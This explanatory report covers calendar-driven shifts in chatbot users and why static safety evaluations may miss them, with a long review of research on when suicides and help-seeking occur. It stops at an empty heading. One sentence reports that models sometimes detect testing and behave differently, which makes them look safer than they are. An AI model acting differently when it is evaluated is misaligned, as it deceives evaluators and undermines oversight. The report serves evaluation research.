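# Calendar-driven changes in chatbot users and the safety tests that may miss them

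## How safety tests work and how users change with the date

The users of a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and their requests, change with the time and date. On a Tuesday morning in term time, much of the traffic probably comes from students with assignments and people at work. On a Sunday night in the school holidays, few students have essays due, most offices are closed, and personal matters make up a larger share of the conversations. The model is the same at both times, but its developer probably tested its safety before release on a set of prompts that didn't resemble the traffic at either time.

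A calendar shift is a change in a model's users or their requests that recurs with the hour, weekday, season, school term or holiday. It matters to anyone judging whether a model is safe enough to release or keep in service, because a test result from one mix of users may not hold for another.

### What a safety test measures

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, a developer sends it a set of prompts and grades the answers. The prompts often stay the same from one model to the next. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional benchmarks as fixed test sets that researchers reuse so that results remain comparable. In a static evaluation, the developer tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before release and does not update the prompts as usage changes.

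*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, separates two goals of testing a model before release. One is to see how the model handles situations that are very rare in real use. The other is to find out what kinds of bad behaviour it shows and how often they will occur once the public has it. For the first goal, testers pick prompts that are difficult, severe or adversarial (designed to provoke a failure), because a random sample of ordinary chats would contain few such cases.

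The same choice is a defect for the second goal. Suppose a model answers 20 out of 1,000 hard prompts about self-harm badly. That 2% failure rate may be far from the rate among people who mention self-harm in ordinary use, most of whom do not write like a tester trying to break the model. It also doesn't measure how many such people there are. Williams and colleagues add that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Estimating how often failures occur requires prompts that resemble real traffic, which a developer can get, for instance, by running past user conversations through the unreleased model.

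### The overall failure rate

Two quantities need separate names. Prevalence is the share of users or messages in a period that show a given condition, such as signs of suicidal intent. The conditional failure rate is how often the model answers badly once a given kind of user or request has appeared. A test on hard prompts bears only on the conditional failure rate, and only on a difficult corner of it. (Williams and colleagues also apply the word "prevalence" to the model's own misbehaviour, which is a different quantity.)

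The overall failure rate, F, is how often the model answers badly across all its traffic. At time t it is a weighted sum:

F(t) = Σ_g w_g(t) × f_g(t)

Here g stands for a group of users or requests, w_g(t) for that group's share of traffic at time t, and f_g(t) for its conditional failure rate at that time. Each message belongs to exactly one group, so the shares add up to 1.

Treating data as a weighted mixture of groups is standard in machine learning. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes in their data, does this with a weight for each "domain", such as a hospital or a region. In safety testing, Yu and colleagues propose something close to a single term of the sum. They multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of that category in real conversations, because a 1% failure rate means something very different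 in a rare category than in a common one. For calendar questions, this method has two limits. It uses a single, undated prevalence figure for each category, and it counts every refusal as a success, which suits requests for dangerous instructions better than messages from people in distress, for whom a flat refusal can be a bad answer.

The date can affect failures by changing the shares w, the conditional failure rates f, or the total volume of traffic. The formula omits volume because volume changes the number of failures but not the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries multiplied by the probability of failure. The invented figures below change one factor at a time for a chatbot that, on a normal day, answers 1% of emotional-support messages and 0.1% of all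 other messages badly.

| Case | Messages | Share that is emotional support | Failure rate for emotional support | Overall failures per 100,000 messages | Bad answers that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term-time Tuesday | 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 190 | 190 |
| Only the mix changes | 100,000 | 20% | 1% | 280 | 280 |
| Only the conditional failure rate changes | 100,000 | 10% | 1.5% | 240 | 240 |
| Only the volume changes | 50,000 | 10% | 1% | 190 | 95 |

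These effects can occur together on a holiday Sunday. With half the traffic and twice the share of emotional support messages, the chatbot would give 140 bad answers. That is fewer than on the Tuesday, even though the risk per message would be nearly 50% higher. A team that tracked only the number of incidents would mistake this for an improvement.

### Changes in the mix and changes in the right answer

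*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual distinction between two kinds of change in data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. The paper's example is a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in snow, which changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. In real concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes.

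A chatbot undergoes covariate shift if more people write about loneliness in the last week of December but a good reply to each of them is the same as it would have been in November, so that only w changes. *WILDS* uses the term subpopulation shift when the same groups return in different proportions. This case is convenient for an evaluator, who can keep the measured values of f, put in the new shares and recompute the total. The calculation does not work if the test left a group out, because there is no f to reweight. *WILDS* calls that problem domain generalization and allows for cases in between, where a group was present but very rare. Conversations with people in crisis could easily be such a case, since a representative sample may contain only a handful of them, too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

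In real concept drift, by contrast, the right reply to the same message changes. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks where to find someone to talk to today. The school counsellor is a good suggestion on a Tuesday in term time, but not on 27 December, when the school is shut. The model may give the same reply on both days, but a careful grader would mark the December one as a failure, so f has risen. A static evaluation with marking criteria written for a normal weekday would miss this increase.

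The two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also describes prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the typical content of each class stays the same. This shift can still change what a particular input is likely to mean. Suppose an ambiguous line such as "I'm so tired of all this" opens one in ten conversations with a person in crisis and one in a thousand other conversations. If 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis, the line comes from a person in crisis about 9% of the time. If the prevalence doubles to 0.2%, the figure rises to about 17%, though nobody has changed how they write. A light reply that was defensible at 9% may not be at 17%.

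*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) argues that this dependence gives the distinction little practical importance. That is reasonable for someone building a classifier that adapts to new data in either case. Evaluators have more reason to keep the distinction, because they need to reweight existing results when the mix changes and write new marking criteria when the right answer changes.

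### Cycles, trends and one-off events

Calendar shift covers only changes that recur. The US Census Bureau's *Seasonal Adjustment Questions and Answers*, written for users of economic statistics, defines seasonal effects as persistent effects that recur at the same time each year, and lists the dates of the school year and fixed holidays such as Christmas among the causes. Days of the week and moving holidays also have effects. For example, if shoppers respond to Easter in the eight days before it, and Easter falls on 4 April, five of those days are in March. Comparing one March with the next would therefore compare different mixes of holiday and ordinary days. For a chatbot, it is safer to label conversations by their distance from the holiday and by the local school calendar than by month.

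Forecasters treat all of these as seasonality, including the hour of the day, because they are predictable; *Time series components*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, makes the point explicitly. Barboza and colleagues represent a cycle as a sine wave,

s(t) = A sin(2πt/T + φ),

where A is the size of the swing, T the length of the cycle and φ a shift that places the peak. With T set to 24 hours this is a fair first picture of daily use. It suits a school holiday less well, since the holiday begins and ends on fixed dates and a smooth curve would blur both edges.

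As a chatbot spreads, its users may become older, younger or more international, and people may grow used to confiding in it. These changes may not reverse in the new year. Other changes are sudden and don't follow a cycle. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. A news story about a chatbot could cause a smaller sudden change.

The separation matters because an evaluator can prepare for a cycle. Žliobaitė does not count periodic seasonality as concept drift unless its timing is uncertain, as with ice cream sales, which peak every summer but start to climb at a different time each year depending on the weather. A developer can know when school holidays will fall without a detector, but needs data from earlier holidays to estimate how much the traffic will change.

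One year of data is not enough to separate a seasonal pattern from steady growth. Suppose emotional support makes up 4.0% of conversations in January and gains 0.1 percentage points each month, reaching 5.1% in December. This could be steady growth or a seasonal pattern with a low January and a high December. Both explanations fit all twelve figures exactly, because each month has occurred only once and a seasonal pattern can assign any value to each month. The following January helps to decide between them, since steady growth would bring the share to 5.2% and a purely seasonal pattern would return it to 4.0%. The Census Bureau describes the general problem as circular, because a moving trend and a seasonal pattern obscure each other. Its software starts with a rough estimate of the trend, then refines the seasonal and trend estimates in turn.

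The minimum amount of data needed to estimate a seasonal pattern depends on the method. *Know your time series*, from the same textbook, gives a minimum of 17 months for one common seasonal model of monthly data, and warns that analysts with too little data are much more likely to find a seasonal pattern that does not exist than to miss a real one. *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007) cautions that meeting the minimum does not guarantee a usable estimate, since noisy data require more. *The X13 Procedure*, a SAS software manual, specifies at least three years of data for the standard version of the Census Bureau's method. These minimums are hard to apply to chatbots. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so its records contain only a few Decembers, and both the model and its users changed between them. Also, if a developer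 released a new model every December, the effect of the release would be hard to tell from the effect of Christmas.

Short cycles are much easier to measure, because a year contains 52 weekends. This affects the choice of sampling window, the span of dates from which an evaluator draws the conversations for a test. Williams and colleagues note that a long window may protect against seasonality, while the most recent traffic may better resemble what the new model will receive. Four recent weeks include every weekday four times but may include no school holidays.

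### Different people or different requests

The share of emotional-support messages can rise on a Sunday night because the same people are asking about something else or because different people have arrived. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) mentions both as reasons prompts change after release: existing users may alter their behaviour, and new users from other backgrounds join them. The first changes the request mix, which is the share of traffic that each kind of request makes up. The second changes the user mix, which is the share that comes from each group of people, such as minors, students or people in crisis.

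The formula can hold both if each group is a combination of a type of user, u, and a type of request, r. Its share of traffic is then a product:

w(u, r, t) = a(u, t) × b(r | u, t)

The first factor, a, is the share of traffic from users of type u, and the second, b, is the proportion of their messages that are requests of type r. A holiday that brings more teenagers online in the daytime changes a, while a student who writes about coursework in November and family in December changes b.

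Sorting messages by topic alone hides this difference and can produce a false alarm about the model. Suppose that "emotional support" includes both adults complaining about work and teenagers in distress, and that the model handles the teenagers worse. If the holidays bring in more teenagers, the failure rate for the whole topic rises even though the model treats each group as it did before. Barboza and colleagues call the general pattern confounder drift, in which a change in a background variable makes the link between an input and its outcome appear to change. An influx of minors also calls for different remedies, such as tests with younger users and perhaps better age checks, than a change of subject among known adults, which calls for tests that cover more topics.

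To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to follow the same accounts across dates, which outsiders can rarely do. Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, and treated each anonymised internet address as one user. This works for many purposes but is weak around holidays. A student who goes home at the end of term connects from a new address and so would count as a new user, just when an evaluator needs to know whether the users are new. The "months" in their study are twelve consecutive slices of the data rather than calendar months, so the design can track drift over time but cannot isolate the effect of a season.

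### Questions for an evaluator

For a given model, the questions build on one another in roughly this order:

1. Does the number of people at risk change with the hour, the weekday or the time of year, and in which direction?
2. Do people in distress look for help at those same times?
3. Do they take their distress to a chatbot, so that the shares w change, and does the change come from new users or from new requests by existing ones?
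4. With the conditional failure rates held fixed, how far does that change move the overall failure rate and the number of bad answers?
5. Which groups, and which dates, did the tests before release sample?
6. Does the model answer the same request differently, or less suitably, on different dates, so that f changes as well?
7. Where the difference is large enough to matter, which changes to sampling, monitoring or safeguards would deal with it?

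## When suicides happen during the week and the year

Death registers are the longest record of when people are most at risk of suicide. Some national series cover fifty years, so researchers can compare thousands of Mondays with thousands of Wednesdays. Suicides are more frequent on some days than on others, although suicide never has a single cause and the date is at most a small influence. In the United States, suicides are least frequent in December, the month that most people would name as the worst.

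### Days of the week and holidays in 26 countries

*Association of holidays and the day of the week with suicide risk* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 1,701,286 deaths by suicide between 1971 and 2019, from 740 locations in 26 countries and territories. Japan accounts for 1,130,219 of the deaths, about two thirds, while Guatemala, represented by one city, accounts for 145.

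The analysis has two stages. In the first, the researchers fitted a separate model to each country's daily totals. It is a quasi-Poisson regression, a standard choice for counts that vary more from day to day than pure chance would produce. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths on day t is

E[deaths(t)] = exp(constant + weekday(t) + holiday(t) + season(t) + temperature(t))

Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the expected count. The multiplier for Monday is its relative risk, which is the death rate on Mondays divided by the rate on Wednesdays, the reference day, with everything else in the model held equal. A relative risk of 1.10 means 10% more deaths than on a Wednesday.

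The holiday term treats Christmas Day, New Year's Day and all other national holidays separately. For each, it has one value for the day itself and others for the two days before and the two days after, all compared with ordinary days outside those windows. The season term is a smooth curve that follows the yearly cycle and long-term trends. Without it, a holiday that always falls in a month with many suicides would appear to raise the risk even if it had no effect.

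In the second stage, the researchers combined the national results in a meta-regression, a weighted average that allows for real differences between countries and between world regions. This stage also pulls each country's estimate towards its regional average, most strongly for countries with little data. This makes those countries' estimates more stable, but it may make the countries look more like their neighbours than they are.

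| Day | Compared with | Lowest national estimate | Highest national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10), Costa Rica | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.25), Chile |
| New Year's Day | Ordinary days | 0.93 (0.75 to 1.14), Japan | 1.93 (1.31 to 2.85), Chile |
| Christmas Day | Ordinary days | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.76), Switzerland | 1.89 (1.01 to 3.56), South Africa |
| Other national holidays | Ordinary days | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.89), United Kingdom | 1.14 (0.97 to 1.35), Chile |

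The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

Among weekdays, suicide risk was highest on Mondays in every country, although the interval for Costa Rica includes zero effect. Mondays accounted for about 15 to 18% of deaths, compared with 14.3% if deaths were spread evenly across the week. Deaths were least frequent on Saturdays or Sundays in most of North America, Europe and Asia, but more frequent at weekends than on weekdays in Central and South America, South Africa and Finland.

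Lee and colleagues report that suicide risk rose on New Year's Day in most of the countries they studied. Another passage in their paper says it rose in all of them, but Japan's estimate is below 1. In Asian countries the raised risk lasted for a day or two after the holiday. The researchers also looked at Lunar New Year in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and saw a change only in South Korea, where suicides fell.

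The pooled result for Christmas Day is a marginal increase in suicides, but it averages opposite regional patterns. Suicides generally fell that day in North America and Europe and rose slightly in Central and South America and South Africa.

Yeh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide risk on Christmas Eve, Christmas Day, New Year's Day*, pooled 28 earlier studies and got a clearer result. Suicides were 17% less frequent on Christmas Day than on an average day (relative risk 0.83, 0.72 to 0.96) and 33% more frequent on New Year's Day (1.33, 1.06 to 1.65). This is compatible with the 26-country study, because 24 of the 28 studies came from Europe or North America, where Lee and colleagues also saw a fall at Christmas. Yeh and colleagues compared each holiday with the average day of the whole year, so their Christmas figure includes the general winter low, which the 26-country study removes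 with a seasonal curve. Their New Year figure may be somewhat high, because a statistical check suggested that small studies were inflating it.

Men's suicides followed the calendar more closely than women's. Lee and colleagues found a stronger weekday pattern and a larger New Year's Day rise among men, and the slight pooled rise at Christmas appeared only among men. Ajdacic-Gross, Tran and colleagues (2015) also found a wider weekly swing among men in *Understanding weekly cycles in suicide*, which covered 127,094 deaths in Austria and Switzerland over four decades. Part of the difference may be that fewer women die by suicide, which makes their patterns harder to detect. In *Seasonal Differences in the Day-of-the-Week Pattern of Suicide in Queensland, Australia*, women had a weekly pattern similar to men's, but it was not statistically significant with 602 deaths in Greater Brisbane and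 765 in the rest of the state.

The weekly pattern differs by age, which matters here because many chatbot users are young. Sunday seemed to protect older Austrians and Swiss from suicide, but not those under 30.

### The yearly cycle

In *Seasonality of suicide*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) counted 1,106,820 suicides by week in 354 communities in 12 countries between 1986 and 2016. For each country they fitted a smooth curve whose end in December joins its start in January, then divided its highest point by its lowest. In most northern countries the curve peaked in April or May and was lowest in December or January.

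The peak-to-trough ratio ranged from 1.05 (1.01 to 1.10) in the country with the flattest curve to 1.47 (1.33 to 1.62) in Romania. It was below 1.2 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. These ratios look larger than the Monday effect partly because they compare two extremes. If the curve is symmetrical, a ratio of 1.2 means the worst week is about 9% above the midpoint.

The peak comes later in more recent North American figures. *Seasonal variations in suicide mortality in Canada* (Lau, Plouffe and colleagues, 2026) covers 40,405 suicides from 2001 to 2015 in every province and territory except Québec. The monthly rate was highest in July and lowest in February, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest was 1.22 (interval 1.00 to 1.47). The ratio was 1.24 (1.01 to 1.52) for men and 1.28 (0.80 to 2.05) for women. The interval for women is too wide to show whether their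 seasonal cycle is larger or smaller than men's, or whether they have one at all.

The Canadian figures appear to be monthly totals, which would make February look low because it has fewer days. Dividing each total by the number of days in the month puts the trough in December and the peak in June, with a peak-to-trough ratio of about 1.23. The December trough matches the United States. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Lowest Suicide Rate Is in December* uses monthly data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and reports that December 2024 had the fewest deaths per day of any month. November was next lowest, and August and July were the highest. It is unclear whether the peak has really moved from spring to summer, because the earlier multi-country study used mostly urban samples and had only six years of American data.

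Christmas falls in summer in the southern hemisphere, so figures from there can help separate the effect of the season from that of the holidays. *Accentuation of suicides but not homicides with rising latitudes of Greenland* lists earlier findings of peaks in October in the Australian state of Victoria, in November in Queensland and in December in Chile, and no cycle in Singapore, close to the equator. South Africa's low in the 12-country study came in June. Most of these places don't have a low in December, as they would if the end-of-year holidays caused it. Brazil fits less well, with peaks in April and October and a low in January, the middle of its summer. Overall, though, the season seems to account for most of the December low in the north, and the fall at Christmas adds to it.

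Whether the seasonal cycle is weakening depends on the country. Yu and colleagues had enough data from before and after 2000 for eight countries. The spring peak shrank in Canada, grew in Spain, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and shifted in Japan. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Lau and colleagues found no overall change in the Canadian pattern between 2001 and 2015, although the pattern for women fluctuated from year to year.

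*Seasonality of Suicidal Behavior* (Woo, Okusaga and Postolache, 2012) reports a ratio of 1.08 for Canada from an earlier 28-nation study. That ratio compares the average spring with the average winter, whereas the 1.22 ratio compares the highest single month with the lowest, so comparing the two cannot show whether seasonal variation has changed over time.

### The belief in a Christmas peak

Researchers have reported for decades that suicides do not peak in December, but in a 2023 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, four out of five American adults picked it as the time of year with the most suicides. *Who is afraid of Christmas?* (Schneider, Liwinski and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of suicidal behaviour and psychiatric emergencies across the whole year. All the studies showed fewer cases in winter, and only one, from Mexico, showed more suicides on 25 December.

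Every season since 1999–2000, the center has counted American newspaper stories that link suicide with the holidays. *The Undying Holiday-Suicide Myth* reports that a little more than half of the 2021–22 stories supported the myth. The share fell to 40% in 2022–23, according to *What's Behind the Holiday-Suicide Myth*. It rose to 58%, or 15 of 26 stories, in 2023–24, according to *Suicide Rate Is Low During the Holidays*.

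In 2024–25, 19 stories supported the myth and 82 corrected it, but 80 of the 82 were the same column in different newspapers, so the totals are weak evidence of a turning point. Counting the column once leaves three separate corrections, which is a better measure of what journalists believe. The full count better reflects what the public saw, because the reprints did reach readers. Corrections outnumbered repetitions in only ten of the 26 seasons.

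Researchers can add to the confusion too. *A systematic review of the association between climate change and suicidality* states that suicide rates peak in December, but it cites a study of suicidal thoughts rather than deaths, and the two can peak at different times.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center gives two reasons why the myth may do harm. Media coverage of suicide can lead to further suicides, an effect called contagion, and a false report of a seasonal wave may make suicide seem more common and more expected than it is. The myth also draws attention away from spring and summer, when more people die by suicide. The first argument rests on research into contagion in general, since nobody has measured how much harm stories about Christmas do, but acting on it has no downside. The center advises journalists to point readers to help instead, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in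 the United States. Befrienders International lists similar services in other countries.

Suicides fall at Christmas in Europe and North America, but not everywhere. If suicides were spread evenly through the year, each day would have 0.27% of them. Yeh and colleagues put Christmas Day's share at 0.66% in Colombia (0.37 to 1.04) and 0.44% in Mexico (0.26 to 0.65). The Mexican interval just includes 0.27%, so the excess there could be chance. New Year's Day, which many people count as part of the same holiday, has more suicides than usual in most countries.

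### Postponed or prevented

Suicides fall before Christmas and rise after it, which raises the question of whether people who would have died in December survive or die in January instead. *Springtime Peaks and Christmas Troughs* (Hofstra, Elfeddali and colleagues, 2018) compared Christmas with other days in December over 21 years in the Netherlands. Suicides averaged 2.33 a day at Christmas, 42% fewer than the 4.02 a day on the other days. The daily number rose on 27 December and again on 1 January, then stayed up for the first weeks of the year.

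Austria had a similar dip. *Nothing like Christmas* (Plöderl, Fartacek and colleagues, 2015) covered suicides there from 2000 to 2013. According to Scientific American's *The Christmastime Suicide Myth*, the study found about 25% fewer suicides around Christmas, with numbers staying low from Christmas Eve until 1 January, which had more suicides than any other day of the year.

If suicides run 25% below normal on the eight days from 24 to 31 December, the shortfall is roughly two ordinary days' deaths. A New Year's Day with 33% more deaths than normal makes up a third of one day's deaths, and even Chile's 93% increase makes up less than one day's. If all the missing deaths were only postponed, the rest would have to occur over the following weeks.

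In Austria, suicides apparently do not rise enough later to make up for the December shortfall. Plöderl (2021), in *Suicide Risk over the Course of the Day, Week, and Life*, used daily data from 1970 to 2017 and reports that the rate returned to about the yearly average after New Year's Day. Part of the shortfall is the ordinary winter low, so the number to make up is less than two days' worth of suicides, but a return to average makes up for none of them. The Dutch data leave more room for postponement because numbers stayed high in January, though only compared with December, when they were low.

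Spring holidays provide a cleaner test. Easter and Pentecost, which comes seven weeks after Easter, both bring a Monday off work in Austria and Switzerland. Ajdacic-Gross and colleagues added up the suicides on each of these days over about forty years and compared the totals with the number expected from the normal weekly pattern. On Pentecost Monday, there were 26 fewer suicides than expected among Austrian men, whose average total for a single day was 144. There were 22 fewer among Austrian women (average 58) and 30 fewer among Swiss men (average 115). The usual Monday peak had mostly disappeared, and none of the groups showed a significant rise on the Tuesday. The researchers conclude that many postponed suicides never happen, and that this is more common among women than men.

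The model tested for a rebound only on the first day after each holiday, so it would have missed deaths spread thinly over the next fortnight. The conclusion is still plausible, because a suicidal crisis often passes and a delay of a few days can therefore save a life.

Suicide attempts fit the idea of postponement better than deaths do. *Attempted suicide and major public holidays in Europe* (Jessen, Jensen and colleagues, 1999), a World Health Organization study of European centres, found fewer attempts than expected before Christmas and about 40% more than expected afterwards. Jessen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attempts from before the holiday to after it. The people who attempt suicide and the people who die by it are overlapping but different groups, since women attempt suicide more often and men die by it more often, so the same holiday could postpone many attempts and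 prevent some deaths.

### Proposed explanations

To explain the weekly and holiday patterns, researchers most often cite the broken-promise effect, which the sociologist Howard Gabennesch proposed in 1988. He argued that people expect weekends, holidays and new years to bring relief, and that this expectation helps them hold on. When the day arrives and little has changed, disappointment can deepen their despair. The theory fits the peaks on Mondays and New Year's Day, and the rise after many public holidays. It does not fit the pattern for holiday Mondays in Austria and Switzerland well, because the Tuesday after a long weekend should be at least as disappointing as an ordinary Monday. It also does not explain why suicides rise at weekends in South America.

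The theory is also hard to test, because it is consistent with a rise in suicides on the holiday as well as after it. Yeh and colleagues mention it as support for the belief in a Christmas peak, while others use it to explain the Christmas dip.

An older idea, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, explains the dips more simply. As *Suicide rates around Chinese and western valentine's days in Taiwan* summarises it, holidays draw people closer together, which increases support. Ajdacic-Gross and colleagues found that suicides in Switzerland fell on Pentecost Monday only among Catholics, and they suggest that a holiday protects more where it still differs from a normal weekend. But company cannot by itself explain why New Year's Day differs, since that holiday is also sociable.

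Alcohol may help explain that exception and the regional differences at weekends. Pattani (2026) reports in *Hidden Risk* that alcohol plays a part in about a third of suicides in the United States. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research linking weekend deaths in Colombia, Brazil and northern Finland to drinking. *Weather and Suicide*, a study of Colombia's five largest capital cities, also links deaths to holidays, and to long weekends in particular. But people drink more at weekends in many countries, including some where weekend deaths fall. Lee and colleagues did not analyse drinking. Their study's senior author, Yoonhee Kim, calls the link a hypothesis in the University of Tokyo's *Blue Monday* (2024) and says that religion and working conditions might also play a role.

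Work stress is the obvious possible explanation for the Monday peak. The peak mostly disappears when Monday is a day off, and the 26-country study found a stronger weekday pattern among people under 65, which both support this explanation. However, deaths do not rise on the Tuesday after a Monday off, when people go back to work. In Austria and Switzerland, every age group except the young also had a similar weekly pattern, and those groups must include many retired people. Comparing employed with unemployed people would give better evidence, but the Queensland study lacked employment data for a large proportion of the deaths.

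The day of rest may matter more than Monday itself. Among Jewish people in the Austrian and Swiss data, for whom the Sabbath starts on Friday evening, suicides fell by nearly half on Fridays and were back to normal on Sundays, though this result is based on only 231 deaths.

None of this applies to the yearly cycle, which researchers usually try to explain by sunlight and temperature. The cycle reverses south of the equator, and Yu and colleagues found that it is larger in colder communities. Both findings support these explanations. The Colombian study found no link between deaths and weather, but Colombia has no strong seasons, so its result is weak evidence about places that have them.

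Sunlight is hard to separate from other possible causes because much else follows the sun, including farm work and social life. The cycle was also larger where unemployment was lower, which light does not obviously explain. Plöderl describes the biological evidence as mixed and adds a suggestion from clinical work that despair can feel worse when everyone else is outside enjoying the sun. The evidence that light and temperature are part of the explanation is stronger than the evidence for any single mechanism through which they might act.

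### Errors, old data and small numbers

Some of these patterns could arise from how officials record dates. If some weekend deaths are recorded as Monday deaths, the Monday peak is partly an artefact. Lee and colleagues simulated this error, and their results held when fewer than 10% of Monday deaths were wrongly dated. At 20%, the peak shrank in the pooled data and in several countries in Central America and Asia.

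Delayed recording seems to have a limited effect on the Monday peak in Austria and Switzerland. If offices catching up after the weekend created the peak, it would have moved to Tuesday when Monday was a holiday, and it did not. The Christmas figures are more doubtful because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, many hospitals close over the holidays, which may delay the confirmation and recording of deaths. Late recording would lower the figures for Christmas and raise those for the following days, as would people postponing suicide until after the holiday.

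Most of the data are old. The American deaths in the main analysis of the 26-country study date from 2001 to 2006, because the National Center for Health Statistics later stopped publishing exact dates of death to protect privacy. All of the study's data are from 2019 or earlier, before the pandemic changed many people's working weeks and before the public launch of ChatGPT. Most of the samples are urban, and the data for some countries come from a single city.

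The effects are also small in absolute terms. Between 1970 and 2017, Austria averaged 4.59 deaths by suicide on Wednesdays and 5.15 on Mondays, a relative risk of 1.12 (1.09 to 1.15). That is about one additional death every two weeks nationwide. Daily counts vary by far more than that, so detecting the difference takes years of data.

*Suicide deaths in the United States rose in 2025* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024, about 133 a day, citing the health research organisation KFF. If the pooled figures applied to the United States, Christmas Day would have about 23 fewer suicides than an average day and New Year's Day about 44 more, or roughly one additional death for every eight million people.

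A small rise in suicides over many days can add more deaths than a larger rise on a single day. New Year's Day adds a third of an average day's deaths. Three summer months at 5% above average add four and a half days' worth, and 52 Mondays at 10% above average add more than five.

### What an evaluator can and cannot take from death statistics

In the northern hemisphere, a chatbot test that draws conversations only from December, because its designers assume risk is highest then, covers the part of the year with the fewest suicides. The evidence is better for including late spring, summer, Mondays and New Year's Day. These patterns vary by country, so conversations need a label for the user's location as well as the date. São Paulo and Toronto, for example, differ in whether suicides rise or fall on Saturdays. Marking criteria can also count it as a factual error when a model tells an American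 user that suicides peak at Christmas.

Suicide statistics do not show how many people in distress will write to a chatbot on a given day. Suicide deaths are rare, and the people who die are not representative of everyone in distress. For example, men account for 78% of the American deaths in the 26-country study. Suicidal thoughts and calls for help may follow different patterns from deaths, and the timing among adolescents seems to follow the school year.

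A country's suicide rate divides deaths by the whole population, which is the same size at any hour, while prevalence in a chatbot's traffic divides the users at risk by everyone using it in that period. The choice of denominator can reverse a pattern. Plöderl reports that slightly more suicides happen between morning and midday than at other times, but that relative to the number of people awake, the peak falls between two and three at night. People who are asleep don't send messages, so the rate among people awake is the better guide to a chatbot's users. Similarly, fewer deaths on Christmas Day would not guarantee a smaller share of users at risk, since the rest of the traffic may fall by a larger proportion.

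The figures also don't help to judge an individual, and Plöderl warns against blindly applying such small effects when assessing a person's risk. A 17% difference between days is tiny compared with the difference in risk between someone who has just described a wish to die and someone who has not. A model or grader that treated such a message as less serious because it arrived in December would be misusing the statistics.

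## When people in distress seek help

Records of suicidal thoughts, self-harm and calls for help are a better guide to a chatbot's traffic than death registers are. These often peak at different hours, days and months from suicide deaths, and from one another.

The number of people who seek help can rise because more people are in distress, because people are readier or freer to ask, or because a service has more staff to answer them. A chatbot is available at all hours, so a pattern that comes only from a service's opening hours should not carry over to it, whereas a change in distress probably would.

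### The time of day

In *Suicidality and mood*, Freichel and O'Shea (2023) measured thoughts directly. Between 2012 and 2018, 10,448 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada visited a research website, chose a test about self-harm, and rated their mood, their desire to die and their desire to hurt themselves. The researchers fitted a model that splits these ratings into a long-term trend and yearly, weekly and daily cycles. All three ratings were worst at about 4 to 5 in the morning and best in the afternoon or evening.

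Self-harm visits to hospitals and contacts with helplines tend to peak in the evening rather than after midnight. *Comparing times of self-harm presentations to hospital emergency departments* (McEvoy, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) analysed 152,474 visits in Ireland between 2007 and 2019. It found that 23.3% of visits were between 8 pm and midnight, compared with 16.7% if visits were spread evenly, and only 9.8% were between 4 and 8 am. *Forecasting call and chat volumes at online helplines for mental health* (De Boer, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) studied 113 Suicide Prevention, a 24-hour Dutch helpline. Online chats peaked at about 8 pm, phone calls were steady from 9 am to 8 pm, and both dipped between 1 and 5 am. Samaritans, a British and Irish helpline, was busiest between 6 pm and midnight, according to *Samaritans busier than ever* (2016).

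These findings are compatible because the website study gives an average per visitor, while the services give a count. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users at 9 pm, 100 of them in crisis, and 1,000 users at 4 am, 30 of them in crisis. Over three times as many people are in crisis at 9 pm, but the share of users in crisis is three times as high at 4 am. A developer deciding how many human reviewers to have on duty needs the count.

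The night-time peak in suicidal thoughts is less certain than the evening peak in hospital visits. Freichel and O'Shea could not tell whether the same people feel worse at night or people who feel worse visit the site then. The proportion of visitors with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts did not seem to vary much by hour, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Research on ordinary mood is also mixed. *Temporal Patterns of Engagement and Sentiment in a Suicide Prevention Mobile App* cites studies of university students who felt worst around midnight, but also a study of healthy adults who felt best in the evening and another that found no daily cycle in overall mood.

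The busiest hours for hospital visits depend on age. In Ireland, visits peaked between midday and 1 pm for children aged 8 to 12, in the hour before midnight for those aged 13 to 17, and between midnight and 4 am for those aged 18 to 25. The midday peak may partly reflect when a teacher or parent notices that something is wrong, since young children rarely go to hospital alone.

McEvoy and colleagues also report that 78.6% of all visits took place outside working hours (defined as 9 am to 5 pm, Monday to Friday). Non-working hours make up 76.2% of the week, so visits were only about 3% more frequent then than if they had been spread evenly. Care was also slightly less complete outside working hours, when 73.3% of young adults received a mental health assessment, compared with 78.2% during working hours.

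### The day of the week

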